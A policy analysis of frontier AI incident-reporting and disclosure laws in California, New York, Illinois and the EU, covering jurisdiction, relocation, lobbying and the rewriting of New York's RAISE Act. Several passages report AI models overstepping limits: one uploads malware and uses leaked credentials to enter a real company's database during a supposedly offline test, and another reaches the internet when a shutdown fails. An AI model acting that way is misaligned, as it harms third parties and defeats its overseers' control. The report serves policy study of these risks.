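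Incident reporting duties are cumulative. From January, a developer covered by all four regimes must report a qualifying incident separately in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels. Choosing a federal rule in California would remove only the Californian report. The New York and Illinois reports would still be due unless those states accepted the federal rule under their own laws, and the choice would not affect duties under the AI Act. This differs from ordinary forum shopping, in which choosing the court or regulator most likely to give a favourable result largely replaces the alternatives, so that a claimant who sues in Texas usually does not have to argue the same case in Delaware.

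Using a designated rule is also a poor example of arbitrage, because California's legislators intended developers to have that choice. The main risk is that the Office might designate a federal rule that looks equivalent on paper, even though the federal agency does little with the reports.

Cumulative duties also limit the value of slow reporting. If an incident qualifies everywhere, a developer gains little by waiting until California's fifteenth day, because it must report to New York within 72 hours and would have to complete most of the analysis for that report. But California would not necessarily learn of the incident sooner, since the New York filing does not go there automatically.

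### What the public can find out

The Office has opened an online portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents in confidence, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. It has not published the number of reports received. As of August, Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed nothing on AI incidents, which is unsurprising because the Office does not have to produce annual summaries until 1 January 2027. The summaries will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

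Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That list does not include foreign regulators such as the EU's AI Office.

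Incident reporting in the EU is just as opaque. The AI Office has not published a count of serious incident reports, and the AI Act requires it to protect confidential information. The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about two hacking incidents, but those requests do not show whether either company had filed a formal incident report. No public record shows whether they filed one about the police tip or the September training run.

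Keeping incident reports confidential can stop attackers and competitors from learning how a model escaped its restrictions. It may also make companies franker with officials. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved in the cases in its October report, both to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it not to.

But secrecy also makes under-reporting hard to detect. Suppose ten reportable incidents occur next year and developers report four. California's annual summary would show four, and a reader could not tell whether developers had reported every incident or fewer than half. If the total rose to eight the following year, the increase could mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers were reporting more honestly.

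Outsiders can check filings only against incidents they already know about, and they learn of most of those from the companies themselves. Philadelphia's police had the false tip in their website's records for 81 days without knowing that it came from an AI model. A victim who doesn't know that a model was involved cannot complain that its developer failed to file a report. Employees are better placed to notice such failures, and California and Illinois protect those who speak up. Outside investigators such as METR can also help when a company gives them enough access.

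Regulators could also compare the reports they receive. If a developer reported an incident to New York that also appeared to meet California's definition, the lack of a Californian report would be suspicious. Such comparisons should become possible next year because New York's office may share information with other government bodies. They would work less well with the EU, because its definition is so different and California cannot readily share its reports with EU regulators.

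Voluntary disclosure is an unreliable substitute for mandatory reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended incident reporting before California adopted it. Rishi Bommasani's research group later found that only three of 13 AI companies it studied regularly reported incidents, according to the Mountain View Voice. Bommasani thinks SB 53's effectiveness will depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources.

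### Should the definitions be broader?

The best argument for a narrow definition is that regulators have limited time. AI models make an enormous number of small mistakes, and reporting each one would make the few that matter hard to find. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts, and a first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million for closer review. That review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. A law that required a report whenever a model showed signs of unexpected internet access could produce millions of useless filings.

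A broad definition could also discourage companies from looking for problems. If the law required companies to report every unusual action their monitoring teams found, some executives would prefer a smaller team. The paperwork would be especially hard for smaller developers, because they too must report incidents under state law.

The case against California's definition is that it mostly covers incidents in which someone has already been hurt. That is odd for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. Safety regulators in other industries learn a lot from near misses. American pilots, for example, have been able to report them confidentially to NASA since 1976.

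In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository during a cybersecurity test that was meant to have no internet access. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. There is no report of physical injury, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, which makes the deception category hard to apply. California's officials might therefore have had no right to an incident report.

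They might still have learned something from the confidential summaries that large developers send of their risk assessments for internal use, but those summaries need not describe individual incidents.

The definition looks too narrow. Legislators could add a short list of near misses that must be reported even if nobody is injured, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to an outside system or continuing to run after its developer tries to shut it down. Such events seem rare enough for a regulator to read about each one. Anthropic's search found only four break-ins of that severity among hundreds of millions of transcripts. The false police tip would stay off the list, which seems right for a spam message from a small model, although the police had good reason to want to know about it sooner.

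A longer list of reportable events would somewhat strengthen developers' incentive not to look for them. Legislators could offset that by requiring developers to monitor their models for the listed events, so that a company that failed to look could not use ignorance as an excuse.

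## New York's territorial clause and the limits of relocation

A developer that dislikes a state's disclosure rules might try leaving the state. New York's law is the clearest about what that would involve. *S. 8828*, the New York State Senate bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, limits the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State".

Moving its headquarters would not take a developer outside any of the four regimes. To escape New York's law, a developer would have to give up its customers there, and it would gain little as long as California and Illinois require nearly the same documents.

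### How far each law reaches

One partial link to New York is enough to bring a model under the Act. If a team in Tennessee trains a model with help from a few engineers in Manhattan, the model is arguably "developed" partly in New York. Where people use the model matters more than the customer's address, so a Manhattan bank that used a model only in its Dallas office might not bring that model under the Act.

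Gluck and Morrison Foerster paraphrase the clause with "operated" instead of "operating". The actual wording is slightly broader, because a model can be operating in New York no matter who runs it.

The clause also applies model by model. Suppose a developer sells one frontier model in New York and lets only its staff in Texas use another. The second model falls outside the Act, so New York would not receive confidential summaries of the risks from that model's internal use. The developer could keep the model outside the Act by denying access to employees in its New York office, which is probably the easiest way to use the clause for regulatory arbitrage. California would still expect a summary from a developer its law covers.

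California's SB 53 is harder to interpret. DLA Piper (2025) found "no specific language relating to developer activity within California", and Morrison Foerster concludes that the law may apply outside the state. Gluck adds that Governor Newsom presented the law as a blueprint beyond California's borders. That is poor evidence of the law's legal reach, since a blueprint is for other governments to copy.

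A California law that doesn't specify where it applies may still have territorial limits, because the state's courts presume that legislators did not intend a statute to govern conduct outside the state unless they made that intention clear. The California Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), a wage dispute. However, AGORA's text of SB 53 includes an instruction to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which could support a broader reach.

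Illinois's courts apply a similar presumption, but the wording of SB 315 gives the state a better argument against it. In the version the General Assembly enacted, the phrase "in whole or in part in this State" appears in the section on disclosure statements but not in the sections on transparency reports, frameworks and incidents. A court could infer that the legislators deliberately left a territorial limit out of the other duties, but it could equally decide that they never considered one.

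Under Article 2 of the EU AI Act, a provider's obligations do not depend on where it is established. The model rules apply to a Texas company with European customers just as they do to a company in Paris, but not to a Texas company that does no business in Europe.

### A Texas developer with a New York customer

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in Austin, trains a frontier model in Memphis and earns $2 billion a year, which makes it a large frontier developer. In 2027 it sells a bank in Manhattan access to the model for $40 million a year. All its other customers are in Texas, and it has no staff or offices in New York, California, Illinois or the EU.

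New York's law covers the model because the bank uses it in New York. The developer must therefore meet all the law's duties for large developers, which extend to events outside the state. If the same model caused a critical safety incident in Dallas, the developer would have to report it to New York.

The main duties in California and Illinois, read literally, also apply, although a court would probably hesitate to enforce them against a company with no connection to either state. The EU's rules do not apply, but they could if the contract also let the bank's Frankfurt branch use the model, because API access counts as placing a model on the EU market.

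Moving a developer's headquarters from Austin to Miami would not change its obligations under the four laws, because none of them depends on where a company has its head office. A move from San Francisco to Austin would weaken California's claim only if the developer also gave up its Californian staff and customers. If 300 employees refused to move and each cost $400,000 to replace, the developer would spend $120 million and still have to provide every document New York requires.

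**The developer blocks users in New York.** It ends the bank's contract and refuses connections from the state. The model then falls outside New York's law, provided that nobody develops or runs it there either. The developer loses $40 million a year in sales. Some New Yorkers might still reach the model by disguising their location. The Act does not specify whether reasonable efforts to keep them out are enough, but the regulator could settle that by rule.

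A developer with customers across the country would lose more and gain less. New York accounts for roughly 8% of the American economy, so if the developer's $2 billion in sales were distributed the same way, blocking the state would cost about $160 million a year. California would still require a framework and a transparency report, which anyone in New York could read online. The developer would also still have to report incidents within 72 hours, because the enacted Illinois law sets the same deadline as New York's rather than California's 15 days.

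Blocking all three states would cost the developer about $520 million a year, since together they make up roughly 26% of the economy. The developer still might not escape California's law, because SB 53 has no clause exempting companies that stop doing business in the state. New York's narrower law is easier to avoid in this respect.

**The developer sells only through a cloud reseller.** It supplies the model to a cloud company in Seattle, which sells access to the bank. Most of the developer's duties probably remain, because it trained the model and the model still operates partly in New York.

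It is less certain whether the developer would have to file a disclosure statement. That section forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing one, so it focuses on the developer's own actions. The developer could argue that it deployed the model to a company in Seattle and did nothing in New York. But using a reseller to avoid this filing, which lists owners and offices, would be expensive, at $8 million a year if the reseller kept 20% of the bank's payments.

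A reseller could also bring the developer under a law that did not previously apply to it. If a cloud company offered the model in the EU, the developer would normally have to meet the EU's obligations for model providers, unless it had clearly excluded the EU market.

| Change | New York | California and Illinois | EU | Yearly cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Covered | Covered on a literal reading, but hard to enforce | Not covered | None |
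| Headquarters moves to Miami | Covered | Same | Not covered | None after the cost of moving |
| Blocks New York users | Not covered, if nobody develops or runs the model there | Same | Not covered | $40 million |
| Sells only through a reseller | Probably covered; disclosure statement disputable | Same, unless the reseller sells there | Covered if the reseller sells there and the developer has not excluded the EU | $8 million |

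### Which courts can hear the case

A law that covers a company is of little use if no court can hear a case against the company. Under the US Constitution, a state court needs personal jurisdiction, which means the company must have enough connection to the state to make suing it there fair.

A company can be sued on almost any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. Courts in another state can hear a claim only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim arises from or relates to that business. In the original example, New York's Attorney General could very probably sue over the model's missing transparency report because of the bank's contract. California's Attorney General would have no comparable contract to rely on, and a Texas court would probably not collect a civil penalty for California.

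The reseller makes this question harder. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), a British manufacturer sold metal-shearing machines through an independent American distributor, and one machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court ruled that New Jersey courts could not hear his claim against the manufacturer. No more than four machines had reached the state, and the manufacturer had not targeted it.

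An AI developer would struggle to get the same result, because it can usually see how much business comes from New York and may provide technical support to large customers there. If it designed the reseller arrangement to keep serving a particular New York bank, a judge would be unlikely to accept that the sale was accidental.

A company can be sued in California over almost anything if it is headquartered or incorporated there. A company incorporated elsewhere can therefore limit the lawsuits it could face in California by moving its headquarters out of the state. But California courts could still hear a claim that it failed to publish a report on a model it sells to Californians, because that claim relates directly to its business in the state.

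### The Commerce Clause after *National Pork Producers*

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even where Congress has not acted. States may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify.

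The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, wherever the farm was. Almost all of California's pork comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. They argued that a state law is nearly always invalid if its practical effect is to control business outside the state, even when it treats local and outside companies alike.

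All nine justices rejected that rule, because many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere. The Court also upheld, by five votes to four, the dismissal of the farmers' claim that the burden on commerce was excessive. The majority disagreed on why that claim failed, and six justices accepted that such claims can sometimes succeed against laws that do not discriminate.

This makes it harder for a developer that sells in California to challenge SB 53. The law treats developers from San Francisco and Austin alike. The burden also looks modest, since California's legislators found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The three laws are so similar that one set of documents should meet most of their requirements, which weakens any objection to having to satisfy several states at once.

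### Does SB 53 reach too far?

A challenger would have a stronger case if it focused on a developer that does not sell in California. The pork law applied only to meat for sale in the state, so a farmer in Iowa could avoid it by selling elsewhere. Under a literal reading of SB 53, the Texas developer could not avoid the law that way, because it already sells nothing in California. It would still have to send California officials regular summaries of the risks from a model that had never left Tennessee.

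*National Pork Producers* left some room for this argument. The Court distinguished the pork law from the Illinois takeover law in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which four justices had criticised for directly regulating transactions outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California used similar reasoning in *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's*. California had required resident sellers to pay artists a royalty on resales of the artists' work, even if the sale took place in New York. The court held that California could not regulate those out-of-state sales.

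The argument becomes more serious if other states copy California. Fifty states could each demand a different framework from every developer in the country, and a developer could not avoid a state's requirement by withdrawing from that state.

California's best reply is that courts don't have to read the law this way. Judges can apply the presumption that a state's laws don't reach conduct outside the state, and they generally prefer an interpretation that keeps a statute constitutional. SB 53 also provides that if one application of the law is invalid, the others survive. If the Texas developer won, it would then be excused, but the law would remain in force for everyone with real ties to California.

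Few, if any, frontier developers lack such ties. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google is based in Mountain View, and all three sell to Californians. The closest real match for the example is SpaceX, which owns xAI, is based in Texas and has a large AI data centre in Tennessee. But xAI developed as a company in Palo Alto, and anyone in California can use its Grok models.

The reply is convincing for models that Californians use, but less so for an internal model that an out-of-state company develops and runs entirely outside California, even if the company sells a different model there. The state could answer that it has a genuine interest in the risks because an escaped model or a cyberattack would not stop at its border. A court might still ask why the same interest would not let California regulate every dangerous factory in Tennessee.

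### Lawsuits so far

A December 2025 executive order created an AI litigation task force at the Justice Department to contest state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws", according to CSIS. One legal ground the order lists for these challenges is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce.

The task force does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, although a recent filing could have gone unnoticed. *National Pork Producers* would make a broad Commerce Clause challenge difficult. The task force could instead argue that federal law overrides the state rules, and SB 53 already does not apply where that is true. But Congress has not passed a frontier AI statute, and an executive order cannot normally override a state law by itself.

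On 15 November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). The case is unlikely to establish how far California's power extends, because OpenAI is based in the state.

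Developers do sue over disclosure laws that matter enough to them. At the end of 2025, xAI challenged a separate California law, AB 2013, mainly on trade secret and free speech grounds. That law requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### Has any developer moved because of these laws?

No frontier developer appears to have publicly attributed a move to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Companies have left California or threatened to leave, but they gave other reasons.

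In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to Senator Scott Wiener that SB 1047, his predecessor to SB 53, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that leaving would not help companies avoid the bill, because it would cover any company doing business in the state. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the next month, so OpenAI's prediction was never tested.

In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if state officials blocked the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI denied planning to leave. The dispute concerned charity law, and OpenAI stayed after reaching an agreement with the state.

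Elon Musk's companies made most of the actual moves. Tesla and SpaceX reincorporated from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. Reincorporation changes which state's law governs disputes between a company and its shareholders, but it doesn't affect whether SB 53 covers the company. Musk also announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas. He blamed a California law on what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity.

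In late 2025, several billionaires, including Google's co-founder Larry Page, reportedly cut ties with California over a proposed wealth tax on its richest residents. Google stayed in Mountain View. Where an owner lives does not affect whether SB 53 covers the company.

xAI's choice of Memphis for its main data centre could also look like relocation. But it began building there in 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, in a disused factory that let it install chips unusually quickly. Training in Tennessee did not take its models outside any of the three state laws.

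This record is weak evidence about the future, because the laws are so new and a company that moved because of them might publicly cite taxes instead. Still, a developer's lawyers could easily determine that moving its headquarters would not remove its duties, so few developers are likely to try.

### Blocking users by state

Blocking users in a state would do more to avoid these laws than relocating, and companies in other industries have withheld products from states for similar reasons. Sony does not sell its Aibo robot dog in Illinois, because the dog recognises faces and the state has a strict law on biometric data. In 2018 Google kept users in Illinois and Texas, which has a similar law, from using a feature that matched selfies to paintings. The social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025, saying it could not afford to comply with the state's age-verification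 law.

Those companies faced much greater liability relative to what they gave up. Illinois's biometric law lets individuals sue for $1,000 if a company violates it negligently, or $5,000 if recklessly or intentionally. A company with a million users in the state could face $1 billion in claims, while Sony earns very little there from its robot dog. The RAISE Act does not let individuals sue, and it caps its main penalties at $3 million per violation.

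No frontier developer appears to block users in California because of SB 53, or to have announced that it will block users in New York or Illinois in January. A developer with one New York customer and an embarrassing safety assessment might find blocking the state worthwhile, but a company with millions of users there would lose far more in sales than it would avoid in fines.

A developer that publishes its model's weights could not rely on blocking New York users, because someone could still run the model in Manhattan, and it would then be operating in the state. The EU's guidelines allow for a developer that clearly excludes a market, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent provision. Even a laboratory in Beijing that had never sought an American customer could therefore fall under New York's law, although the state would have great difficulty collecting a fine.

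## The rewriting of New York's RAISE Act

Lobbying against a strict disclosure law usually costs far less than leaving the state that passed it. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature approved in June 2025 was stricter in most respects than the version that takes effect in January 2027. Before signing the bill, Governor Hochul got legislators to agree to replace most of its text with language from California's law.

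New York copied a larger market's rules and ended up with a weaker law than its legislators had passed. This doesn't fit very well with either of two well-known scholarly theories about what happens when several governments regulate the same companies. The theories are that a large market's strict rules spread to other places, and that governments weaken their rules to attract or keep businesses.

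### Two theories of how rules spread

The political scientist David Vogel set out the first theory in *Trading Up* (1995) and called it the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers had to meet them to sell cars in the state. Other states later adopted California's limits. A company that already meets a strict standard has less reason to fight it elsewhere, and may support it if its competitors would struggle to comply.

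*The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, lists five conditions that explain why EU rules so often spread around the world. The government must control a large market, have regulators who can enforce its rules, and want those rules to be strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for each market. If all five conditions hold, companies may follow the strict rule worldwide even if no other government adopts it.

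The second theory is the race to the bottom, and the standard American example is company law. A business can incorporate in Delaware while operating entirely elsewhere, and critics argue that states competing for incorporation fees have weakened protections for shareholders. Other scholars think the competition has improved the law, because investors avoid companies incorporated under bad rules. Either effect depends on companies being able to choose which state's law applies to them.

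These theories predict that public documents should spread without any new law, because anyone can read a safety framework that a developer puts on its website for California. Confidential risk summaries should spread only if other governments demand them, because a developer can send them to Sacramento and nowhere else. A race to the bottom should be weak, since a developer cannot escape New York's law by moving its offices. If one happened anyway, we would expect New York to offer developers lighter rules than California's.

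### From the first draft to the final law

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, drawing on SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed (MultiState's *The RAISE Act*). The table compares the March draft (published by the New York State Senate) with the version that passed in June (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) and the 2026 amendment.

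| Subject | March 2025 draft | Passed in June 2025 | Amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Same | Over $500 million in revenue; basic duties for smaller frontier developers |
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer may not deploy them | Same | No ban |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
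| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | None | None |
| Public risk summary for each new model | None | None | Yes, from large developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalties | 5% of training compute costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The bill had already lost several of its strongest provisions by the June vote, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. Besides the audits and employee protections, legislators dropped two clauses that would have made regulatory arbitrage harder. One required courts to disregard a corporate structure that affiliated companies had designed to avoid liability, if it would hinder the recovery of penalties. The other required large developers to tell the Attorney General each year how much they had spent on training compute.

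The change to penalties also favoured the biggest developers. Under the March draft, a developer that had spent $500 million on training would have faced a penalty of up to $25 million for a first violation. The June version set the maximum at $10 million, which was lower than under the March draft for any developer that had spent more than $200 million.

California's law cannot explain these early cuts, because it did not exist yet. CSIS attributes the loss of the audits to fierce opposition.

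The second round of cuts removed the ban on deploying dangerous models. The June version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a weapon killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people. Under the amended Act, if a developer's tests suggest that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the developer must publish a summary of the results but may still release the model unless its own framework forbids it.

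The June ban would also have applied to some models used only inside a company. Its definition of "deploy" included using a model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for work such as developing and evaluating models. A developer that wanted an unreleased model to run its accounts might have needed to publish a safety protocol first.

The range of reportable incidents also shrank. The June version covered weight theft, unauthorised use, critical failures of a developer's controls, and models acting on their own, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's September 2026 incident, in which a research model reached the internet and an automatic shutdown failed, fits that list much better than the amended one. OpenAI could still have argued that the incident was not evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties.

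The San Francisco Public Press describes the new definition as applying only after harm has occurred. This is true for stolen weights, but a model that deceives its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

In other respects, copying California made New York's rules stricter. The June version placed no duties on a company that had spent $100 million or less on training frontier models, while the amended Act gives every frontier developer some basic duties. Like California, it also requires large developers to publish risk summaries and to provide confidential summaries about internal use. The amended Act lowers the casualty threshold from 100 people to more than 50 and adds a model's escape from human control to the list of dangers.

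Replacing the spending test also had mixed effects. It exempted well-funded laboratories with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, from the main duties. But it also removed a cost threshold that would gradually have excluded more models as computing became cheaper. The June version covered a model only if its final training run used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, except that models distilled from a frontier model counted if their computing cost more than $5 million. An H100 chip performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to do 10^26. That run would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour, which is above the $100 million threshold, but about $87 million at $1.25 an hour, which is below it.

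### Who asked for what

New York's governor can negotiate changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. The governor signs the original bill, and legislators then pass a second bill with the agreed changes, known as chapter amendments (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The talks are private, so outsiders know more about what groups campaigned for in public than what they requested in meetings.

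Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October 2025 that several groups wanted a veto, including the trade associations NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, attacked Bores, who was running for Congress.

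Alphabet and Meta focused their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025), but their spending does not show which changes they sought.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that technology lobbyists argued for matching state laws so that companies would know what to expect. The local industry group Tech:NYC seems to have wanted less uniformity than Hochul proposed, since sources told Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's. After Hochul signed the act, Tech:NYC welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" (*Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025)).

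Hochul's opening proposal in December replaced the whole bill with SB 53, almost word for word. The news outlet City & State obtained the draft, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, then won some concessions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul had wanted California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the sponsors kept New York's 72 hours, which can start as soon as a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Developers must also describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California requires only a description of their approach. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will supervise developers.

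The sponsors could not save the spending test or the ban on dangerous models. Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach.

Hochul explained the change in a signing memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, objecting that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In her press release, she praised the result as a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources suspected that Leading the Future had scared her, but her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions. Both sides raised money for her campaign. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000, and opponents of the bill helped her fundraise in San Francisco.

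Federal pressure may also have mattered. About a week before Hochul signed, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) reports that a leaked draft named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published order did not mention it. That omission gave a state worried about a federal challenge some reason to copy SB 53.

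The rewriting of the RAISE Act looks only slightly like a race to the bottom. Opponents did appeal to New York's fear of losing business. The American Innovators Network warned of lost technology jobs, and *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a letter published by the R Street Institute, predicted that the bill would deter investment. But New York never undercut California, and its final law is stricter than California's on deadlines, fees and penalties for repeat violations. A weaker law would not have given New York's developers an advantage, because the Act treats every model used in the state alike.

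The California effect explains more. On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) used it in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible* to argue for their own bill. Ten weeks later, Hochul used SB 53 to weaken their bill. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that SB 53, intended as a floor, would "suddenly become the ceiling". California's example probably made it easier for New York to pass a law but harder to pass one stricter than California's.

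### Illinois's audits and California's auditors

Illinois's SB 315 follows the template of California's law but adds the yearly independent audit that New York's legislators had abandoned. People everywhere will be able to read the redacted audit reports.

The audit duty survived strong industry opposition, although the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support fits Vogel's theory, since companies that already have detailed safety frameworks may find an audit easier than their competitors would. The two companies may also have hoped to influence a future federal law.

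New York's March draft contained a similar audit requirement, but the version the legislature passed did not, although NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the state "initially passed" one. Illinois may have borrowed wording from the draft, because it gives a newly large developer the same 90 days before its audit duty begins. Illinois could also have taken the idea from California, where SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote, according to CSIS.

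Lawyers disagree about how consistent state AI laws are now that Illinois has passed its own. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state laws, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common model and notes that the Illinois Act also stops the state's cities from regulating AI themselves. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a developer can use nearly the same documents in all three states, but only Illinois will require it to pay an outsider to check whether it follows them.

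Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty (2026)). Even if that estimate is high, few developers could give up all three states, so Bradford's condition about market size seems to hold. But market size has not made audits universal. CSIS found a mandatory audit in a Michigan bill that was far from passing, while a Massachusetts bill left outside evaluation optional.

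In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two more AI laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, including independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The governor's office called the standards the nation's first (CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*), but WilmerHale counts California as the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia.

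California's system for recognising auditors does not require developers to hire one, and neither does SB 53. The new laws could make such a requirement easier to add, because legislators could no longer object that nobody had set standards for auditors. If Illinois's audits create a market for this work, California's system might also influence who gets it.

### One framework for several markets

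Bradford's theory implies that developers should publish one safety framework instead of a version for each region. Three leading developers seem to do roughly that:

- OpenAI publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.
- Anthropic published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* in December 2025 for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It kept its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary commitment.
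- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as updated in September 2025, set no separate standards for different regions.

The main division at OpenAI and Anthropic is between a voluntary safety policy and a document written for regulators. Neither company appears to promise a safer model to Europeans than to Californians.

The frameworks differ more in content than in geography. Google DeepMind's 2025 update added harmful manipulation, so Americans can read how the company handles a risk that the EU's Code covers but the state laws do not. Anthropic's compliance framework, as first published, concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, which is closer to California's list. Because Anthropic signed the Code, it would also have to address manipulation for the AI Office, in a later version or a separate document.

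A 2025 study from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited by CSIS, also found that several companies' frameworks closely matched the Code's safety measures. This does not prove that Brussels or California caused the match, because developers were publishing frameworks before any of these laws took effect. New York's legislators acknowledged in the amended Act that the practice was already common. The laws made it mandatory and specified what the frameworks must include.

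The documents that developers send to regulators have not spread in the same way. The AI Office and California each receive confidential documents that neither has to share with the other. We would expect this from Bradford's last condition, since a confidential filing is easy to keep separate.

### Shared origins

CSIS argues that the American and European regimes developed together between late 2023 and 2025, through the same experts, companies and civil society groups, and doubts that the rules spread from one place. President Biden's executive order came first and supplied the compute threshold that most state bills still use. The EU's negotiators, who were working on their own rules at about the same time, also used the order as a reference point.

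Some of the same people were also involved in both the California and EU rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani helped lead the Code's work on transparency and co-wrote the expert report that informed SB 53. Because few companies can build frontier models, legislators in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels mostly heard from the same ones.

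Shared ideas are a good explanation for the regimes' common basic design, but a less convincing one for the final text of the RAISE Act, which Hochul's office took directly from California. The San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions New York imported match California's wording by about 95%, which is too close for the two texts to have been written independently.

The earlier history fits CSIS's account better. Bores adapted SB 1047, a failed California bill, and sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing his bill. Even the 72-hour deadline that New York's legislators defended against California's 15-day deadline had appeared in SB 1047.

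### What New York's case can show

Whether California's influence strengthened or weakened New York's law depends on what would have happened otherwise. The final Act drops the June 2025 bill's ban on dangerous models and most of its duties for laboratories with little revenue, but it still adds several duties compared with having no law. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused California's text, so having no law may be the more realistic comparison.

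That adds little to the public documents California already required. Lapowsky says copying SB 53 in New York would be largely redundant, except that a second Attorney General could punish violations. The final Act does somewhat more, because New York's regulator will receive incident reports sooner than California's and can consider extra reporting or publication requirements by rule. If it uses that power, New York's requirements could again exceed California's without a new statute.

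New York's negotiations alone cannot show how often convergence weakens disclosure. Illinois faced similar lobbying a few months later and added a duty that both larger states had rejected. The outcome in New York also depended on the governor's power to demand a rewrite after the legislature had voted.

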